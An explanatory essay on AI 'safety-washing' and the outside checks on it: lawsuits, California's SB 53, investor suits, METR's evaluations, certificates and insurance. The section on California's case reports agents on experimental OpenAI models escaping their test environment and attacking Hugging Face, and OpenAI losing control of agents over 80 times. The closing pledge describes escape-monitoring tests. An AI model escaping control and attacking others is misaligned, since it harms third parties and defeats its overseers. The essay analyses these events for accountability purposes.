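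*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its views on safety might bring it "heightened scrutiny" and "disproportionate regulatory action". President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a hoax, so a company that only wanted favours from the government would have been wiser to keep quiet. However, the warnings of September 2026 came shortly before the midterm elections, when AI companies could hope for a friendlier Congress.

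Many people who have no AI to sell give the same warnings, which shows that the warnings can be sincere. Coxon gave up a job over them. This is evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger as an advertisement, though it doesn't prove that executives are sincere.

Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's share prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and makes most of the problems of controlling AI sound routine. One would expect the prospectus to say more about danger if danger were such good advertising. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory of the statement, makes a related complaint in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He describes a television interview in which Amodei was asked whether AI could kill everyone and started talking about Coxon instead. Critics therefore accuse Anthropic both of exaggerating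 the danger and of playing it down.

Both criticisms could be right if Anthropic adapts its message to its audience, as American companies do with their environmental claims. According to Constantin, the Center for AI Safety says Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage. Lawyers' caution about what may go into a prospectus could also explain some of the difference.

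A warning can also be sincere, accurate and profitable at once, just as a fire-alarm company benefits from a justified fear of fire. Amodei's forecast about biological weapons is a reasonable test of accuracy, but the result is so far unclear, because nearly three years later Anthropic still could not say whether its models had crossed that threshold. Researchers could more easily test whether warnings sell AI, by showing investors or business customers the same model with and without a warning and asking what they would pay. Whatever the result, warnings don't show that a company is careful, because a reckless company can issue the same ones.

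### Safety research that mostly measures ability

Until 2024, most accusations of safety-washing were about companies' publicity. Ren and colleagues extended the charge to research when they found that many safety benchmarks largely measure general ability. Scores on MT-Bench and on TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, correlated strongly with general ability. A more capable model knows more facts, so it does better on TruthfulQA even if it is no more honest. More capable models did not reliably do better on some other tests, such as those for social bias, and they scored as more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

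"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" recommended that researchers report how closely any new safety benchmark tracks general ability, and design benchmarks that don't track it. Some of the same researchers followed this advice in 2025 with a test called MASK, which establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Larger models held more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them. TruthfulQA, an earlier benchmark, would have hidden this difference because it does not separate accuracy from honesty.

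A benchmark can still be useful despite the correlation, because a model that understands instructions better may cause fewer accidents. Ren and colleagues' figures also cover only models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations may have changed since. The figures are a good reason to distrust a company that presents a higher score as proof of safety work, but they don't show that any company chose its benchmarks to mislead.

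### Innocent explanations and how to test them

It can also be hard to tell whether a company is safety-washing when it changes a standard just before it applies. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic revised its policy so that its security standard for dangerous models no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic may have weakened the standard because it was about to fail to meet it. Or it may have realised that no developer could yet meet the old standard, and corrected it before it applied.

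A company can also publish flattering results sooner than awkward ones. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 with impressive benchmark scores and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google said the report came later because the release was experimental, although the public could already use the model.

Lobbying is the hardest method to see because it takes place in private. In 2023, while Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation, OpenAI asked European officials not to treat general-purpose models like its own as high-risk, according to documents TIME obtained. In October 2026, a draft federal law that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the draft would override state laws without a strong enough federal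 standard and would require the government to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and took its risk thresholds from California law, and that Anthropic would revise parts of it. Legislators often accept a weaker bill because a stronger one can't pass. Even Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. The episode looks more like a dispute over how much to concede than proof of a secret campaign against regulation.

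The table sets out one case for each method, with the evidence that would help to distinguish safety-washing from an honest decision.

| Method | Documented or alleged case | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague pledge | Amodei promises to take as long as is necessary to be confident that models are safe | Nobody can yet define a precise test for future models | Written criteria from before a release, and whether the company ever delayed a model because of them |
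| Redefined threshold | Anthropic narrows a security standard eight days before releasing a model that must meet it | The old standard was unrealistic or unclear | Internal assessments showing whether the company expected to fail the old standard |
| Selective results | Google publishes Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability scores weeks before its safety report | The safety report was not ready | The dates and results of every safety test, including unpublished ones |
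| Safety research that mainly tracks capability | Developers cite gains on benchmarks that also rise with general ability | More capable models may be safer in that respect | Whether the score improves between models of equal ability |
| Public support with private lobbying | OpenAI calls for regulation but asks the European Union to exempt its models from strict rules | A company can support regulation and oppose a particular rule | Full lobbying records, compared with public statements from the same months |

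Outsiders with access to enough models can check the benchmarks. For the other methods, the best evidence is usually in a company's own files, and the OpenAI documents became public only because journalists obtained them.

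## Courts, embedded evaluators and insurers as checks on safety claims

A court can order an AI company to hand over its internal records, and an evaluator who works in the company's offices can read some of them without an order. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that won't answer its questions. Any of these could make false claims about safety riskier for a company, but there is little evidence yet on whether they do, because the most important lawsuits and evaluations began only in 2026.

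### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. As Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. The states say that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and violence and given dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of creating a façade of safety, partly through an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research.

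This is probably the 20% that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team. A court could order OpenAI to reveal how much the team received, and to hand over emails that could show whether executives lied or meant to keep the promise and failed.

In response to the states' lawsuit, OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate that version. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

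None of the eight cases has reached trial. They represent fewer than eight separate investigations, because the states share lawyers and large parts of the complaints are identical. Florida had already sued in June, and its request for a temporary injunction was still being considered after September 28, according to Digital Policy Alert. Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman later in October, as reported in Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

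Suits like these can be very expensive. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. But a settlement ends a case before the court decides whether the company's claims were false, so if OpenAI settles, its customers might never find out.

### What California learned about OpenAI's tests

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within weeks, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, that they intended to take "decisive action". Eight of the fifteen had sued by the end of October.

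California sued separately on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The attack mainly threatened people who were not ChatGPT users, but the state could sue on their behalf.

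California had begun by demanding records, serving a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint says OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But the complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

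OpenAI has said it found nothing close to the July attack. Both statements could be true if most of the 80 incidents were minor. Nobody can judge whether they were without the details that California says OpenAI refused to provide. The investigation produced a number that a scorecard's voluntary questionnaire probably wouldn't obtain, but not enough information to interpret it.

### Punishing danger and punishing deception

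A state can accuse a company of doing something dangerous or of deceiving people about the danger, and Florida's case against OpenAI does both. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. The state also wants a ruling that OpenAI breached its duty of care and that selling ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable harm to the community.

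OpenAI could satisfy the demand about misrepresentation by deleting the word "safe" from its website, but it would probably have to change ChatGPT to satisfy the other demands. California's complaint also combines the two approaches, using the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

If the law punished only deception, it could fall hardest on the companies that promise the most. Suppose one developer promises that its filters will block 99% of dangerous requests, and they block 98%. A rival promises nothing and blocks 60%. Only the first developer has made a false claim, although its product is much safer. Its lawyers might then advise it to promise less, and customers would lose a way to compare the two. Laws against dangerous conduct reduce this problem because they apply even to companies that promise nothing.

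### California's rules on catastrophic risk

The California Legislature has also passed a law specifically about what AI developers say. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the truth about whether they do.

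The ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This protects honest mistakes, but it means California would have to examine what a company knew when it made the statement. The law covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A false claim that a chatbot is good for teenagers would fall under ordinary consumer law instead.

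SB 53 makes it harder for large developers to respond by saying nothing, because they must publish a framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. But each company still decides what its framework promises, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause would therefore have been lawful if the company followed this procedure.

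SB 53's penalty is small for companies of this size. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps it at $1 million per violation and lets only the attorney general sue. If a shortcut in testing saves $15 million, a single fine would not deter a selfish company even if it were certain to be caught. Consumer law may be a stronger deterrent. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land. If a court counted every misled customer as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 million for 100 customers, the same as SB 53's maximum for one false statement, and $10 billion for a million customers. No court has yet decided how to count violations in this case.

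At least one public complaint has been made under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had complied with the law. The dispute shows how vague wording can protect a company even when it is legally required to keep its promises.

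From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly report on serious AI safety incidents, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. The report will combine the incidents and leave out names. It may help legislators see how common such incidents are, but customers won't be able to use it to avoid a careless company.

### Statements to investors

Investors can sue a company that misled them about safety. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), lawyers who advise companies, report in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that American investors filed 16 AI-related class actions in 2025, up from seven in 2023. Their main example is a suit against General Motors and its driverless car company, Cruise.

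Cruise had described its cars as "fully driverless" and claimed they had "Level 4 autonomy". In March 2025, a federal court ruled that investors could sue over the phrase "Level 4", because an engineering standard defines it and the court could compare the cars with that definition. The court ruled that they couldn't sue over "fully driverless", because reasonable investors would take it to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel.

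The same case shows how reports to regulators can expose a misleading story. After one of its cars hit a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. In fact, the car had dragged her about 20 feet, which Cruise had to report to regulators. The court compared the two accounts and, without deciding whether the investors were right, allowed them to argue that Cruise had knowingly misled them.

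Pao and colleagues advise companies to check the facts behind every claim about AI before making it, which should reduce false claims. But they also say plain, nontechnical language is safer in public statements, because courts are less likely to measure it against a definition. Courts often treat general talk about safety as "puffery", meaning promotional language that nobody should rely on. A company can therefore lower its legal risk by replacing a testable promise with a vague one.

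The law is stricter about a share prospectus, where investors can sue over a serious false statement even if the company did not mean to deceive them. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate in its prospectus, although a warning that something might go wrong is rarely false.

Investors who sue can recover only the money they lost on their shares. If investors react to AI companies as mildly as they did to polluters, a false claim about a danger to the public may cost shareholders too little to be worth a lawsuit.

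### METR inside Anthropic

An evaluator inside a company can examine its claims earlier than a court can, because lawsuits usually begin after something has gone wrong. In October 2026, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR runs on donations and has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations.

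Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. Accenture partners with Anthropic to sell Claude to businesses, so it has more to lose than METR by publishing a harsh report.

The terms of METR's work with Anthropic have changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the older terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it altogether, though it did neither. Under the terms METR described in November, Anthropic can redact any information that isn't already public, but METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted information.

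The first reports under these terms came out on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models might speed up AI research dangerously. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this doubt, which is good evidence that the evaluators could disagree with the company in public. However, the doubt became public almost four months after July 15, and a developer can build better models in that time.

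Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible concern in an AI race, but Anthropic decides what qualifies. SB 53 is stricter about the documents it requires companies to publish. It allows redactions only on listed grounds, such as trade secrets and security, and requires companies to keep the full text for five years.

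METR, which had access to the redacted evidence, wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure about it. An evaluator can therefore read a company's files and still be unable to say whether a claim is true, let alone whether the company believed it.

OpenAI gave METR less access and more restrictive terms when METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. METR could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about the model's training, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. A favourable report is more convincing under Anthropic's newer terms because METR can tell readers that something is missing. But Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily, and an evaluator that hopes to keep its access may hesitate to be harsh.

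### Certificates

A certificate could summarise an evaluation for people who will never read one, but it signals safety only if careless companies find it hard to get. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a useful certificate would have to cover what happens when people use an AI system, as well as how the model answers test questions, because a hospital and a toy company might use the same model with very different results. The certifier would also have to keep checking after release, because users and models change. An organisation that promotes certification published the paper, but these requirements are not just advertising, because they make the organisation's proposal harder to carry out.

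If AI companies choose and pay their certifiers, the certifiers will have the same conflict of interest as the auditors of Gujarat's factories did. The remedy tested in Gujarat included assigning auditors at random, which would be harder for AI because few certifiers have the necessary skills.

### Insurance and rare disasters

Insurers have a better reason than certifiers to be accurate, because an insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay for the damage. According to Trout, insurers can make companies safer by inspecting them, requiring particular safeguards, charging careless companies more, and refusing to pay if a company broke the terms of its policy. A company that lied to its insurer might therefore lose its cover when it needed to make a claim.

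Suppose an insurer covers losses of up to $1 billion. If a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss each year and a careless one has a 0.5% chance, their annual premiums should be about $1 million and $5 million, before the insurer's expenses and profit. The careless developer could save up to $4 million a year by becoming careful. If both companies published their premiums, customers could also see which one the insurer considers riskier.

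But the insurer would struggle to tell careful developers from careless ones. If it covered five developers for ten years, the chance of seeing no disaster would be 95% with five careful developers and 78% with five careless ones, so a clean record would be almost worthless as evidence. Insurers would have to rely on near misses, inspections and expert opinion, and AI changes so quickly that old evidence may not apply. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism until the US government agreed to share the losses.

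A premium also reflects only what the insurer might have to pay. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, its price will be about the same whether the worst accident would do $1 billion of damage or $100 billion. Once a company has insurance, it also has less to lose from an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes made things worse by underpricing risk to win customers, or by encouraging customers to meet requirements only on paper and hide information.

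Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to want the others inspected, much as nuclear companies did. A single insurer would also avoid price competition between insurers, but it would still have to estimate a risk that nobody has observed.

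### How the checks compare

| Check | What it verifies | Who pays | Who can block publication | What a false claim costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State consumer suit | Whether claims misled customers | Taxpayers or the state's outside lawyers, and the company for its defence | A judge can seal documents, and a settlement can prevent a ruling | Penalties for each violation, or a settlement |
| SB 53 | Statements about catastrophic risk, and whether a large developer followed its framework | California, to enforce it | The company can redact on grounds listed in the law | Up to $1 million per violation |
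| Investor suit | Whether statements misled investors | Usually the investors' lawyers, for a share of any award | A judge can seal documents, and a settlement can prevent a ruling | Investors' losses on their shares |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's assessment of its own risks | METR's donors | Anthropic can redact non-public information | No fixed penalty, but METR can disagree publicly |
| Certificate | Whether a product or company meets a standard | Usually the company | Depends on the contract | Loss of the certificate |
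| Insurance | The chance and size of insured losses | The company, through its premium | Insurer and company usually keep the details private | A higher premium or a rejected claim |

### Turning a vague pledge into a testable one

Suppose a company says: "We test our most powerful models in secure environments and monitor them constantly." Nobody outside could show that this was false until an agent escaped. The company could instead make this pledge in January 2027:

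- Measure: every three months, an outside evaluator stages 300 attempts to escape from the test environment, and the monitoring system raises an alarm within ten minutes every time.
- Date: the evaluator finishes the first round by March 31 and publishes the number of missed attempts by April 30.
- Access: the evaluator chooses the times without warning the staff who run the monitoring, and can read all the system's logs. The company can redact how an attempt worked but not how many the system missed.
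- Consequence: if the system misses any attempt, the company forfeits $50 million that it has already deposited with a bank, and it stops testing new models until it passes a repeat.

If each attempt is independent of the others, a monitoring system that misses one attempt in 100 has a 5% chance of passing, and one that misses one in 10,000 has a 97% chance. A company with the worse system should therefore expect to lose about $47.5 million per round, and one with the better system about $1.5 million. If the pledge brings in $10 million of extra business per round and other costs are small, only the company with the better system gains by making it.

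Even under this pledge, the monitoring system might catch every staged escape attempt but miss one that a more capable model invents, so the evaluator would have to keep adding new kinds of attempt, including some based on the attack on Hugging Face. The pledge also covers only escapes, so a company could pass every round while its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice.

A company whose lawyers prefer vague language is unlikely to volunteer a pledge like this, but a large customer could demand it in a contract, and an insurer could make it a condition of cover. If a large developer included the pledge in its published framework, California could fine the company for breaking it.
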